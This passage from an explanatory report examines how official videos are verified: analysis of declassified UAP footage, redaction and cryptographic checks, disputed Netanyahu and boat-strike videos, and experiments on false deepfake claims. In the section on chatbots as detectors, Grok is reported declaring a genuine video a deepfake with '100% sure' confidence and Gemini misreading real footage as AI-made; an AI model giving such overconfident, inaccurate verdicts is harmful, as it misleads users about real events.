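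Calculating even the angular rate requires knowing how far the camera was zoomed in, because the file shows an object's movement between frames in pixels, which have to be converted into angles. The table compares the PURSUE videos with "Go Fast", a well-known Navy video that the government released in 2020 with its on-screen display intact.

| Quantity | Purpose | "Go Fast" | The 112 PURSUE videos |
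|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per radian | Converts movement on the screen into an angular rate | Not needed, because the display gives the camera's angles | Recoverable in one video |
| Range | Gives speed across the line of sight, and size | On the display | In none |
| Change in range | Gives speed towards or away from the camera | From successive readings | In none |
| Aircraft's velocity | Separates the object's motion from the aircraft's | Speed, but not compass heading | In none |

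In 33 of the videos, the operator or the tracking system turns the camera throughout to keep the object near the centre, so the object barely moves on the screen however fast it is going.

#### PR113 and the missing range

The one video with a recoverable angular scale is PR113, which an infrared camera recorded over the western United States in 1996. A dark object crosses the picture in about a tenth of a second and is visible in only four frames. The picture also has a row of tick marks labelled from 5 to 35. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu take these to be degrees below the horizontal, which would mean that the picture has about 2,030 pixels per radian. The object moves 142 pixels per frame at 30 frames a second:

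142 × 30 ÷ 2,030 ≈ 2.10 radians per second

The object's image is about 25 pixels long, so its size is 25/2,030 of its range. Each row below fits the video equally well.

| Range | Speed across the line of sight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 21 m/s | 12 cm |
| 95 metres | 200 m/s | 1.2 metres |
| 1,000 metres | 2,100 m/s | 12 metres |
| 3,000 metres | 6,300 m/s | 37 metres |

At 10 metres the object could be a small bird. At 1,000 metres it would be as long as a bus and moving at about six times the speed of sound. The 95-metre row would fit a balloon hanging still while an aircraft flew past it at 200 metres a second. PR113 may well show a bird, but the only reason to think so is that birds are common. The measurements don't favour a bird over a craft, though a single range reading could decide between them.

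#### A ship as a ruler

PR149, a 2023 video from the Middle East, shows how an object of known size can help viewers estimate speed. A small object crosses the picture above a cargo ship, covering about two-thirds of the ship's length each second. Ships of that class are 150 to 200 metres long. If the object was as far away as the ship, it was crossing at 99 to 132 metres a second, well below the speed of sound. If it was between the ship and the aircraft filming it, it was slower. It could have been 15 centimetres long and moving at 22.5 metres a second.

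Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu conclude from a redacted video that the object's speed relative to the aircraft wasn't supersonic. Their limit is still useful, although it covers only motion across the line of sight and so doesn't rule out a fast approach towards the camera.

### How AARO resolved "Go Fast"

In the "Go Fast" video, recorded by a US Navy F/A-18F off Florida in January 2015, a small pale object seems to race just above the waves. AARO's *Case* (2025) explains the apparent speed using the same 34-second video that anyone can download, because the original file and its metadata are no longer available. The analysis was possible only because the video shows the range, the camera's angles, and the aircraft's altitude, speed and tilt on screen.

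At one point the display shows a range of 4.0 nautical miles, or 7,408 metres, with the camera pointing 29 degrees below the horizontal. The object was therefore 7,408 × sin 29°, or 3,591 metres, below the aircraft. The aircraft was at 7,620 metres, so the object was about 4,029 metres (13,200 feet) above the sea.

Thirteen seconds later the range was 3.4 nautical miles and the camera pointed 35 degrees down. AARO worked out the object's new position in the same way. The aircraft had flown about 2,470 metres along a gentle curve, while the object had moved only 265 metres, or about 20 metres a second. That is about 45 mph, the figure AARO (2024) had given in slides for the Senate. If the object had been at the surface of the sea, the same camera angles would have implied a speed of about 390 mph.

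This first estimate left out the wind, which was blowing at 69 mph at the object's height. Correcting for it requires the aircraft's compass heading, which the display doesn't show, so AARO repeated the calculation for every possible heading. The object's speed through the air was between 5 and 92 mph, depending on the heading. A drifting balloon would fit only the low end of that range, and the speed is that low only if the jet was flying roughly into the wind.

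AARO determined whether the object had moved in an extraordinary way, but it still doesn't know what the object was. One of its partners estimated that the object was a metre across or less, like a small drone or a bird. A sceptical reader can work out the altitude again with a calculator, which nobody can do for a PURSUE video.

### Six objects over the Persian Gulf

On 29 July 2025 a US Air Force crew in the Middle East reported six small, round objects that were "able to change directions quickly and simultaneously". The crew estimated the objects' speed at 480 mph and their altitude at 22,000 feet. The Department of War released the infrared video, PR135, in September 2026. The aircraft's own altitude and location are blacked out in the crew's report.

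Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues (2026), in *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video*, argue that the six objects in PR135 were probably birds. Their main evidence is a regular variation in brightness, whose rate doesn't depend on range. As a bird flaps, the area facing the camera changes, and so does the bird's brightness. The objects are too small in the video for wings to be visible, so the researchers measured the brightness of each one in every frame for about five seconds. All six brightened and dimmed steadily, 7.1 to 7.9 times a second, by 12 to 26 per cent. They were out of step with one another, as flapping birds would be.

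#### Ruling out the camera and the file

The video's compression could have caused the flicker, because it repeats a pattern of frames 7.49 times a second, in the middle of the measured range. To test this, Haqq-Misra and colleagues inserted artificial dots of constant brightness into the video, moved them across the screen at the objects' speed and compressed the result with the same settings. The dots flickered by at most 1.7 per cent. Compression would also have made all six objects flicker at the same rate and in step. Faulty pixels in the sensor flickered too, but most strongly at 1.5 to 3.3 times a second.

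The researchers then ran the same measurement on infrared footage of flying animals near Las Vegas. It came from the Galileo Project, a Harvard-based group that looks for signs of alien technology. The animals' brightness pulsed 3.4 to 10.0 times a second, so the method does pick up wingbeats.

#### Where the 480 mph came from

The first ten seconds of PR135 show a small island with a tower, some buildings and a pier. Haqq-Misra and colleagues matched these to a map of Qaruh, off Kuwait, which gave them a scale. Relative to the sea, the group was moving at 665 mph, faster than the crew had estimated.

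But without a range, this is only the speed of the point on the sea directly behind the objects. As the aircraft flies forward, that point slides backwards even if the objects are hanging still. This effect is called parallax, and for a motionless object

speed of the point = aircraft's speed × object's height ÷ (aircraft's height − object's height)

The aircraft was flying at about 83 metres a second. If the objects were stationary at 78 per cent of its height, the point on the surface seen behind them would move at 83 × 0.78 ÷ 0.22, or about 294 metres a second (roughly 660 mph), in the opposite direction to the aircraft. This matches the crew's report of flying north-west and seeing the objects go south-east. Parallax could also explain much of the crew's description of simultaneous turns, because everything on the screen shifts together whenever the camera turns.

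At that height, each object would have been no more than 27 centimetres across. (The crew's report actually gives the speed as "48" followed by the letter O. The researchers read this as 480, as the official caption does, but 48 mph would be a more ordinary speed for a bird.)

Parallax shows only that the objects could have been slow. A faster, more distant group could have crossed the screen in the same way, so the case for birds depends mainly on the flicker.

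#### What could refute the bird hypothesis

The weakest part of the explanation is the height. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that the aircraft was at about 5.8 kilometres, which would put slow objects at about 4.6 kilometres. Few birds fly that high, although some migrating waders do, and it was 11.22 p.m. local time. The estimate is uncertain because it assumes that the objects kept a constant speed as they crossed the picture. A check based on how quickly the island grew on the screen gave a similar answer with a wider margin of error.

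No species fits perfectly either. Terns nest on the island, but they beat their wings more slowly than the objects flickered. Ducks and waders beat theirs at about the right rate, but their wingspans are at least twice the 27-centimetre limit. They would fit only if they flew almost straight across the camera's view, which would hide most of their wingspan, or if their wings didn't show up in infrared. Swallows fit the size limit more easily.

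In video shot at about 30 frames a second, something that pulses 22.4 times a second looks the same as something that pulses 7.6 times, so the apparent pulse rate alone doesn't rule out a propeller.

The government could test the bird hypothesis by releasing data that it may already have. If a range reading put the objects near the sea, they really were moving at about 665 mph, which is faster than any bird flies. The display setting would also test the hypothesis. Birds at 4.6 kilometres would be much colder than the sea, so they would look bright only if the display showed cold things as bright. The setting is blacked out, but the island's tower looks dark although the air around it was warmer than the sea, which suggests that the display did show cold things as bright. If it instead showed warm things as bright, the objects were warmer than the sea, which would be strong evidence against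 the hypothesis.

Birds are the best explanation offered so far for PR135, and the government has accepted similar evidence before. AARO's *Presidential UAP Transparency Initiative* describes a 2023 video from Europe in which the office classified the objects as birds with more than 95 per cent likelihood, partly because they pulsed at a rate consistent with wingbeats. Haqq-Misra and colleagues also found pulsing in 27 objects in 12 other PURSUE videos, and 17 of those objects passed a stricter statistical test. One of those colleagues, the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb, leads the Galileo Project and has spent years looking for extraterrestrial intelligence, so he had little reason to favour birds as the answer.

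### The argument over redaction

AARO says officials redact the files to protect the identities of witnesses, the locations of sensitive sites, and information about military operations, aircraft and sensors. It adds that no redaction concerns "the discovery of UAP or related phenomena".

Outsiders can't check that assurance, and even if it is true, it may not help them much. A range reading is information about a sensor, because a rival could use it to work out how far away the camera can follow a small object. An honest official who followed AARO's rules would therefore black it out, even though outsiders need the range to tell a bird from a hypersonic craft.

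The black redaction boxes in PR135 failed to hide the location, and researchers estimated the aircraft's altitude from a tower, a pier and a free map. Critics can say that the redactions frustrated scientists without keeping the secret. An intelligence officer could instead conclude that more should have been redacted, and remove the island from future footage.

The critics' best example is "Go Fast", since its release shows that numbers from a fighter's targeting camera aren't always too sensitive to publish. Age matters too, since a rival would probably learn little from a range reading taken in 1996 unless newer equipment still works in much the same way. Trevithick points out that the military can publish footage from advanced sensors quickly when it suits its message, yet it had still not released any imagery of three unidentified objects shot down over the United States and Canada in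 2023. Some members of Congress think the Pentagon is also holding back whole videos. *Pentagon begins releasing new files on UFOs* (Binkley and Kim, 2026) reports that Representative Anna Paulina Luna demanded 46 videos that whistleblowers had identified.

Kopparapu told Hanks (2026), in *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos*, that the most important missing measurement was perhaps the distance from the camera to the object, ideally tracked over time. He and Haqq-Misra also want flight logs, camera angles and any matching radar tracks, but they accept that some of this was never recorded. An infrared camera doesn't measure distance by itself, and the PR135 crew didn't report measuring it. Some cases would therefore stay unresolved even if the government released everything it had.

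### Ways to allow checking without full release

An agency can let outsiders check part of a claim while keeping most of a recording classified. Several of the methods for doing this work properly only if the agency starts using them on the day of the recording, so they are of little use for old recordings.

#### Publishing a hash at capture

The same-day hash that would protect the minister's video also works for a file that stays secret. If a classified camera had filmed the object, the ministry could publish the file's hash that night and release the file ten years later, once the camera was obsolete. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Galileo did something similar in 1610, when he circulated a scrambled sentence and later unscrambled it to announce that Saturn looked triple.

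A hash of a long video reveals nothing useful about it, but a short piece of data needs more protection. The "Go Fast" display gives range to a tenth of a nautical mile, so a rival could hash all thousand values up to 100 miles and see which one matched. To prevent this, officials can add a long random number to the data before hashing it and reveal that number later.

Publishing a hash for every recording would also show rivals how many recordings the sensors made. The agency could instead put each day's hashes in a list and publish one hash of the list, even on days when nothing happened. If the recorder numbered its files in order, outsiders who later saw the list could spot a missing file, which would help them judge whether the record was complete.

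Unless the camera signs each file as it records, the public must still trust the agency not to commit to several invented versions and later release whichever suits it. A commitment also doesn't force the agency to release anything.

Computer security researchers use commitments to prove later that they had found a software flaw by a certain date. There is no public sign that the US military made commitments for the PURSUE videos. Haqq-Misra and colleagues archived copies of the 13 videos in which they found pulsing, with a hash for each, but a hash made after release can't show how a video differs from the classified original.

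#### Hashing each field separately

With a single hash, the agency has to release the whole file or nothing. A more flexible system would store readings such as the range, camera angles, altitude and location as separate fields, add a different random number to each, and hash each field separately. The camera would then sign the list of hashes. To release the range but keep the location secret, the agency would publish only the range and its random number. Anyone could hash the two together and confirm that the result matched an entry in the signed list.

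For a case like "Go Fast", six fields would be enough to reproduce AARO's first estimate: range, the camera's two angles, and the aircraft's altitude, speed and tilt. None of these fields gives the aircraft's location. The same method can work for the picture if the camera divides each frame into tiles and hashes each one, but the published tiles must be exact copies, without further compression.

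The agency would still choose which fields to release, and it might publish a range only when the figure was convenient. It could reduce suspicion of this by announcing in advance which fields it would release for every UAP case. The public would also have to trust that the instruments were accurate.

Some digital driving licences already work this way, so a shop can check a customer's age without seeing their address. C2PA manifests also refer to each assertion by its hash, and the standard lets an editor remove some assertions if the removal is recorded. No military is known to have released UAP sensor data this way. Many targeting cameras would first need better records, since AARO notes that they aren't required to produce video suitable for rigorous analysis.

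#### Cleared outside examiners

For existing recordings, the most practical method is to give outside experts security clearances and show them the originals. They could publish a narrow conclusion without revealing the exact data. If PR113's original includes a range, for example, they might say only that the object was less than 50 metres away. Anyone could then calculate that it was crossing at less than 105 metres a second and was less than about 62 centimetres long.

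Governments have used cleared examiners before. In January 1953 the CIA showed UFO reports and films to a panel of scientists led by the physicist Howard Robertson. The panel thought the bright objects in one film, from Tremonton in Utah, were probably birds. But it met for only a few days, its report advised the government to debunk UFO stories, and the CIA kept the report secret for years, so people who distrusted the CIA had little reason to be reassured. Critics also doubted the independence of the White House panel on the Vela flash.

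The UAP Science Advisory Council looks like a modern version, but it would lack the essential feature, access to classified UAP material, as Kovac reported in July in *The White House goes all in on aliens* (2026). Skeptic's *Michael Shermer Named to White House UAP Science Advisory Council* (2026) says the council was formed at the White House's request. Loeb leads it, and its members include Shermer, a prominent sceptic, and all six of the PR135 study's authors. It has no budget beyond some travel expenses, and it reports to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and to a board whose members' names are secret. Haqq-Misra told Hanks that the council hopes to recommend what data future releases should include.

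If the council got clearances, the public would have to trust that officials had shown it the right files and let it publish what it found. A hash published at capture would let the examiners confirm that they had seen the file recorded on the night. Letting the government's critics choose some of the examiners, and guaranteeing that any examiner could publish a dissent, would help the public trust that officials had not suppressed the findings.

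#### Proving what the redactions changed

Viewers of a redacted video can see the black boxes, but they can't tell whether anyone also altered the rest of the picture. A zero-knowledge proof could settle this, because it lets someone prove that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result without revealing the data.

The camera would sign the original video. After officials added the black boxes, a program would check that the original's signature was valid and that the public version matched the original outside the boxes. The agency would then publish a short mathematical proof that it had run this program on a signed original and that both checks had passed. Anyone could verify the proof without seeing the original.

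Cryptographers have built working prototypes of such proofs for photographs, including ones that allow cropping and resizing. Video is much harder because of its size. The one-minute video PR135 contains about 1.7 billion pixels, and producing a proof takes far more computing than comparing two files. No government is known to have published redacted UAP footage with such a proof.

A proof that the boxes are the only changes would strengthen the case that a video is authentic, but it wouldn't reveal the range underneath. Without revealing the readings, the agency could also prove a statement about them, such as that the signed range and camera angles put the object's speed below 100 metres a second. This calculation is tiny compared with checking every pixel. The proof would still depend on what the sensor measured. If the camera had measured the distance to a cloud behind the object, a valid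 proof would give the wrong speed.

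## Whether doubters accept further proof

Range readings, cleared examiners and zero-knowledge proofs can persuade only people who are willing to count them as evidence. Some people who call a genuine video fake would accept better proof, while others will find a reason to reject any further proof. The first comments from both groups look much the same.

Two governments have recently had genuine footage dismissed as AI-generated. In March 2026 the Israeli prime minister's office released a series of videos to show that he was alive, but doubters kept changing their objections. In September 2025 Venezuelan ministers said an American video of a missile strike was made with AI, and little more than a week later one of them was treating the deaths as fact.

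### Netanyahu's proof-of-life videos

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Over the next two weeks, Iranian state media and social media users spread rumours that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead or injured. The rumours were hard to answer because nearly all the recent footage of him came from his own office. Reuters reported that he had visited bombed towns, a hospital and military bases with little or no media access (Lubell and Elwelly, 2026, *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*).

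On 12 March Netanyahu held his first press conference of the war, by video link. Someone circulated a blurry still in which the edge of his right palm looked like a sixth finger. *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference* (Tuquero, 2026), published the next day by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, showed that he had five fingers on each hand throughout. Viewers had reasoned from the still that the video must be AI-generated and that he must therefore be dead. Even a real sixth finger in the video would have been weak evidence of AI, since the best generators now rarely get fingers wrong, and an AI-generated video wouldn't have shown that he was dead, because a living politician can also use AI.

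Three days after the press conference, Netanyahu posted a video from a café outside Jerusalem, in which he joked about the rumours and held up both hands. Reuters matched the room to older pictures of the café and confirmed the date from photographs and videos of the visit that the café had posted that day. The café also shared surveillance footage, according to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026).

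The café's pictures were much better evidence than the prime minister's video, because his office didn't make them. The office would have needed the café's owner and staff to help fake the visit and to keep quiet when reporters asked about it. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, sent a team to the café two days later.

Many commenters were unconvinced. The table lists the objections that Tuquero (2026) recorded in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* and Chopra (2026) recorded in *What's real anymore?*.

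| Date in March | New evidence | Who supplied it | Objection that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Press conference by video link | Netanyahu's office | He has six fingers |
| 15 | Café video showing both hands | Netanyahu's office | The coffee doesn't go down, and a screen in the shop says 2024 |
| 15 | Photographs and videos of the visit | The café | Mostly the same complaints about the first café video |
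| 16 | Video of him meeting people outdoors | Netanyahu's office | His ring disappears |
| 17 | Video with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee | Netanyahu's account, with an American official on camera | His ears are the wrong shape |

Experts examined the café video as well. GetReal Security, a detection company that Hany Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results but could read a 2026 date on the shop's screen. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that the human rights organisation WITNESS passed the video to three independent teams, all of which found no significant evidence of AI manipulation. Doubters could still point to a detection tool that had rated the same video 96.9 per cent likely to be AI-generated.

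#### Why more videos didn't help

Doubters had some reason to discount the later videos. If Netanyahu had died and his office was hiding it with AI, the office would have released reassuring videos, just as it would if he were alive. For anyone who took that possibility seriously, a third video from the same office was almost no evidence either way. But this was a poor reason to discount the café's photographs or the ambassador's appearance, because if he were dead, each would have required someone besides his office to lie.

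The odd details were also weak evidence, because a large crowd searching a compressed video will nearly always find some. A one-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames. If one frame in a thousand of a genuine clip contains something strange, such as a ring lost in the blur, the chance that the clip contains at least one such frame is 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 83 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because neighbouring frames often share a fault. Even if every fake contained such a frame, finding one would multiply the odds that the clip is fake by only about 1.2.

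Tal Hagin, an analyst who specialises in verifying war footage, told Chowdhury that people whose claim had been disproved moved on to the next supposed clue without dealing with the mistake. That fits the table, but public comments can't show how common it was. Some of the people who complained about the coffee may never have believed in the sixth finger. People satisfied by the café's photographs probably stopped posting, which would make the most stubborn doubters look like the whole audience.

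The best available count has the same weakness. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times across six platforms between 9 and 17 March, according to data Tuquero obtained from the monitoring tool Rolli IQ. A count of posts doesn't measure belief, because it can include jokes, questions and denials that quote the rumour. A single total for nine days also can't show whether posting slowed after the café came forward.

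Some doubters said what would satisfy them. National Herald's *Amid AI videos and silence, questions linger over Netanyahu's status* suggested that Netanyahu could take questions from an international press pool. The request was sensible, even though the article also repeated rumours that he was in a coma. Reporters from several countries could have asked questions that his office had no time to prepare for, and each could have described the meeting independently. He later opened a press conference by saying that he was alive, but the claims continued, according to DW's *Viral claims about Netanyahu's alleged death* (2026).

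### The boat strike of September 2025

On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a speedboat in the southern Caribbean. President Trump posted a video of the strike and said that it had killed 11 members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, who were carrying drugs.

Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, replied that the video was AI-generated. As evidence, he quoted at length from an answer by Google's chatbot Gemini, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported. Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, also said on state television that the footage appeared to be AI-generated.

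Reuters ran initial checks on the video, including one with a tool for detecting manipulation, and found no evidence that anyone had altered it, but said it was still verifying it. This caution was appropriate because outsiders had only the posted copy. Daren Dhoray, a cybersecurity specialist, told the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian that a detector might label a real video as AI if someone had run it through an AI tool. He said nobody could be sure either way without the original file.

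The evidence that did most to settle whether the strike had happened came from San Juan de Unare, a town on a fishing coast in Venezuela. Journalists from El Pitazo, an independent Venezuelan outlet, went there and spoke to relatives and neighbours of the dead, who said that 11 men had left on the night of 1 September in a 12-metre boat with four engines. Eight were from the town and three from nearby. Families posted the men's names and photographs online. These people had no reason to help Washington, and to fake the story, several households would have had to lie about the deaths of relatives their neighbours knew.

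Cabello spoke about the strike again on 11 September and called it murder. "They openly confessed to killing 11 people," he said, according to a Reuters report in Baird Maritime's *Targets of US boat strike were not from narco-terrorist gang*. He said that Venezuelan officials had made their own inquiries, that families wanted their missing relatives back, and that none of the dead had been gang members or drug traffickers.

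Cabello may never have believed that the video was fake, so his change of position does not show that the families' evidence persuaded him. Once relatives were mourning in public, denying the deaths would have insulted his own citizens, while acknowledging them let him accuse the United States of a crime. His reversal is strong evidence that the strike happened, because it contradicted what he and his colleague had said. It is much weaker evidence that the victims were innocent, since that claim suited his government.

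By mid-September both governments agreed that an American strike had killed 11 people, but they disagreed about who those people were. Washington had published very little to support its description of them. El Pitazo reported, citing its sources, that two other boats had carried drugs along the same route that night, which makes trafficking more plausible but doesn't show what was on this boat. The video couldn't settle the dispute, because aerial footage of a boat doesn't identify its passengers or cargo.

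Trump's video was also incomplete. In November 2025 the Washington Post reported that the military had struck the wreck a second time, which the video didn't show, and killed survivors. The White House then confirmed the second strike. While officials and journalists argued about whether the video was real, few people asked what happened after it ended.

### Chatbots used as detectors

In both disputes, people treated a chatbot's opinion as a forensic result. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users on 13 March that Netanyahu's right hand clearly showed six fingers. It later said it was "100% sure" the café video was a deepfake. One of its reasons, that a prime minister wouldn't chat about secret operations in a café, was a guess about behaviour rather than evidence from the video. Grok partly backed down after users gave it more information about the café.

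Gemini's answer about the boat had similar faults. It called the explosion cartoonish and the water unnatural. It also described the word "UNCLASSIFIED" on the screen as typical of AI-generated content. The US military routinely puts that marking on footage it releases, so a real video was at least as likely as a fake one to carry it.

Neither chatbot's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. In Liang and colleagues' test, even the best general-purpose model, a newer Gemini, was right less than two-thirds of the time. If it erred at the same rate on real and generated clips, its verdict of "fake" would multiply the odds that a clip was fake by only about 1.7. A minister who quoted that figure would have had a much weaker case.

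People have better reason to trust Grok on other kinds of question. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a test of 188 posts in which an earlier version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Most people who ask Grok to check a post want to know whether a stated fact is true, and the paper found that only about 5 per cent of answered requests concerned whether an image or video was authentic. A user who gets several sensible answers about the news could easily assume that Grok is equally good at examining video.

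Community Notes, the system in which X's users write and rate corrections, made matters worse. A note under Netanyahu's outdoor video cited the vanishing ring and called the footage fake. Contributors could not get an opposing note displayed under the video, because X shows notes that call a post accurate only to other contributors. A contributor who knew the video was real could only add a note to the posts attacking it or try to vote the false note down.

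### Experiments on crying fake

Neither dispute had a control group, so neither can show how much a false claim of fakery changes people's minds. Experiments can measure this, though most have studied politicians caught in a scandal.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest set of experiments, five in all, conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no reply from the politician, while others read an invented reply that called the story false. One version of the reply stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

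In two of the experiments, some participants read the politician's words and others watched a short video of the same words. Among those who read the text, a false denial raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect in this field. In the first experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

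After the video, three of the four comparisons showed no significant benefit. The exception, in November 2022, was the reply blaming opponents, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That experiment took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and more of its participants had heard of deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues also point out that the wording wasn't quite equivalent, since calling a written story false is a denial, while calling a video a deepfake accuses someone of making it.

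Support for the politician didn't always change along with belief in the story. Only the fifth experiment, which used text alone, asked directly whether the politician had said the words. In that experiment, belief fell from 44 per cent without a reply to 36 or 35 per cent with one. The earlier experiments asked vaguer questions and mostly found no clear effect on belief. Some people may support a politician who fights back while still believing the story.

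In one experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that a false denial raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but adding a fact check that rejected the denial removed almost all of that gain. This is encouraging, though the denial's effect was small and only borderline significant, and participants saw the fact check straight away.

#### A later result for video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians clearly benefited from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. In early 2024, they showed 182 people, mostly German students, a real clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Participants then read either a false claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology.

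| Rating from 1 to 7 | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, first politician | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, second politician | 4.12 | 3.32 |

These differences are large, but the experiment lacked a comparison group that saw no reply. An apology confirms that the clip is real and that the politician behaved badly, so part of the gap may come from the apology lowering the ratings. An exploratory analysis also attributed only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings, about a sixth, to people thinking the video was fake.

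Both sets of results may be right. Many of Schiff and colleagues' participants had probably seen some of the clips before, while hardly any German students would have known a state legislator from Connecticut. Public awareness of deepfakes had also grown by 2024. Both explanations suggest that an unfamiliar official video would be easier to discredit today than the American clips were in 2021. Both experiments also predate the generators of 2025 and 2026.

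An extraordinary claim should be even easier to discredit, because it starts from much lower odds. Suppose a viewer gives even odds that a politician made an offensive remark, and talk of deepfakes cuts the video's likelihood ratio to 2. The viewer will still think the remark probably happened. A video of the object over the bay with the same ratio would leave the object almost as improbable as before.

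### Labels and fact checks on genuine footage

Supporters of signed footage hope a visible label will restore belief in real video. Researchers have studied warning labels on doubtful content more than labels that mark content as genuine, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

Warnings modestly lower belief in the items that carry them, according to the research review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). But when only some items carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. A platform that labels most AI videos may therefore make the fakes it misses more convincing.

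Labels can also reduce belief in things that are true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) discusses earlier work in which an AI label lowered trust even in accurate headlines. Viewers could likewise distrust an official video that carries such a label because someone brightened it with an AI tool. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of research on synthetic images and video, warns that viewers may also make the opposite mistake and take a credible record of a file's origin as proof that its content is true.

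Young and colleagues did not study in detail how users respond to provenance information, leaving that to later research. C2PA's badge may therefore be accurate without anyone knowing how much it changes a sceptic's mind. A useful experiment would show participants the same genuine official video with and without a provenance label, after some of them had heard a rival call it fake.

Fact checks that confirm something true have been tested more directly. Wack and Warren cite research on claims about the Olympics in which such checks strengthened belief in accurate information. But *Thinking Hard, Thinking Smart* (Lee and Chung, 2026) found, in an experiment with 988 people, that fact checks calling a news article's claim false changed judgments more than those calling it true. One likely reason is that participants already tended to believe the articles, so confirmation had less room to change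 their judgments. Confirming that a video is real might have more effect when many people already think it is fake, but that is a guess.

People rarely see such confirmations. Professional fact-checkers mostly look for falsehoods, and only about 8 per cent of the verdicts in a large collection of their work were "true". Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests in which users asked Grok to check posts on X in January and February 2026, just before the Netanyahu rumours. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 per cent true. About half of what these users questioned may therefore have been accurate, though this estimate relies on Grok's own judgment and includes sarcastic requests.

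Contributors to Community Notes wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts that users had asked Grok about, but X displayed none of the notes. Other contributors rated these notes helpful 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.0 per cent for notes calling posts misleading. The simplest improvement would be for X to display confirming notes that meet the same standard as critical ones. Wack and Warren didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, so the benefit would still need testing.

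Some doubters distrust the source of a recording, which a better label or fact check would not address. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on an AI-generated recording from Sudan's civil war. In the comments, 37 per cent expressed distrust of the source, while only 10.3 per cent mentioned AI. These commenters were right to reject the recording, but they did so mostly for political reasons. People who reject footage because of who posted it would probably reject a genuine recording from the same account too, and a signature would only confirm that it came from someone they distrust.

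### The UAP files and the giant UFO

Few viewers have called the US government's UAP videos fake, but fakes spread alongside them. Soon after the first release on 8 May 2026, a post on X announced the new archive and attached a clip of American soldiers finding a giant UFO on the ground. Thai PBS Verify's *Video of giant UFO discovery in U.S. is AI-generated* (2026) found that the release was real but the clip was not part of it.

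Thai PBS Verify reported that a detection tool had rated the clip 91.5 per cent likely to be AI-generated. That score shouldn't carry much weight, since another tool rated Netanyahu's genuine café video 96.9 per cent likely to be AI-generated. There was better evidence: the clip wasn't among the files the government had released, and reverse image searches found no reliable source for it. A complete public list of official files lets anyone check in a few minutes whether a supposed government video came from the government, without having to judge whether it looks real.

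Earlier polling suggests that official videos can shift opinion about UFOs without settling what the videos show. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought some UFOs were alien spacecraft rose from 33 per cent in 2019 to 41 per cent in 2021. Between the polls, the Pentagon officially released three Navy videos, including "Go Fast". UFOs also received a great deal of news coverage in those two years, so the videos may not have caused the rise. If they did contribute, people moved towards a conclusion that the footage didn't support, because AARO later calculated that the object in "Go Fast" wasn't moving unusually fast.

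A poll on the 2026 files would need to ask separately whether people think the videos came from military cameras and whether they think the objects were extraordinary. Someone who answers yes to the first question and no to the second has understood the files well, but a poll that asked only about belief in UFOs would group that person with someone who thinks the Pentagon made the videos with AI.

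### Which doubters moved

The clearest changes of opinion were among people with little at stake. Participants in the American experiments had no strong reason to defend a retired politician. A single false denial changed some of their answers, and a single fact check apparently changed them back. An official body that answers a false accusation quickly has a good chance of persuading people like these, who probably make up much of any audience even though they post very little.

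Venezuela's interior minister changed his position once Venezuelan families provided evidence. Better footage from Washington might not have had the same effect, because his government could have called that fake too. He may have changed his position more for political reasons than because he was persuaded, but the families' evidence had made the old one hard to defend. For the minister with the video of the bay, similar evidence would be a rival country's fishing crew saying they also saw the object.

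The people still posting about Netanyahu's ring and ears were the least likely to change their minds, and his office mostly gave them more of the kind of evidence they had already rejected. The office would have done better to ask the doubters, before filming anything, which test they would accept and who should run it. Anyone who had asked for a press pool and then ignored what it reported would have found it harder to claim they wanted proof.

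## Whether verification can keep pace with a catastrophe

For people to reach shelter or high ground in time, officials have to warn them before anyone has finished checking the threat, and often before there is any video to check. By contrast, Netanyahu's office had days to agree on a test with its doubters, and a claim about an unidentified object can wait years for analysis.

A warning also needs less proof, because people can sensibly take shelter from something that probably won't happen. As a rough rule, acting now makes sense when

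probability of disaster × harm that acting now prevents > cost of acting

Suppose stopping trains over a bridge causes 1 unit of harm and a train on a broken bridge would cause 10,000. Stopping them makes sense if the chance of serious damage is above 1 in 10,000. But if acting tomorrow would prevent just as much harm, officials can usually check first.

### Minutes: Hawaii's false missile alert

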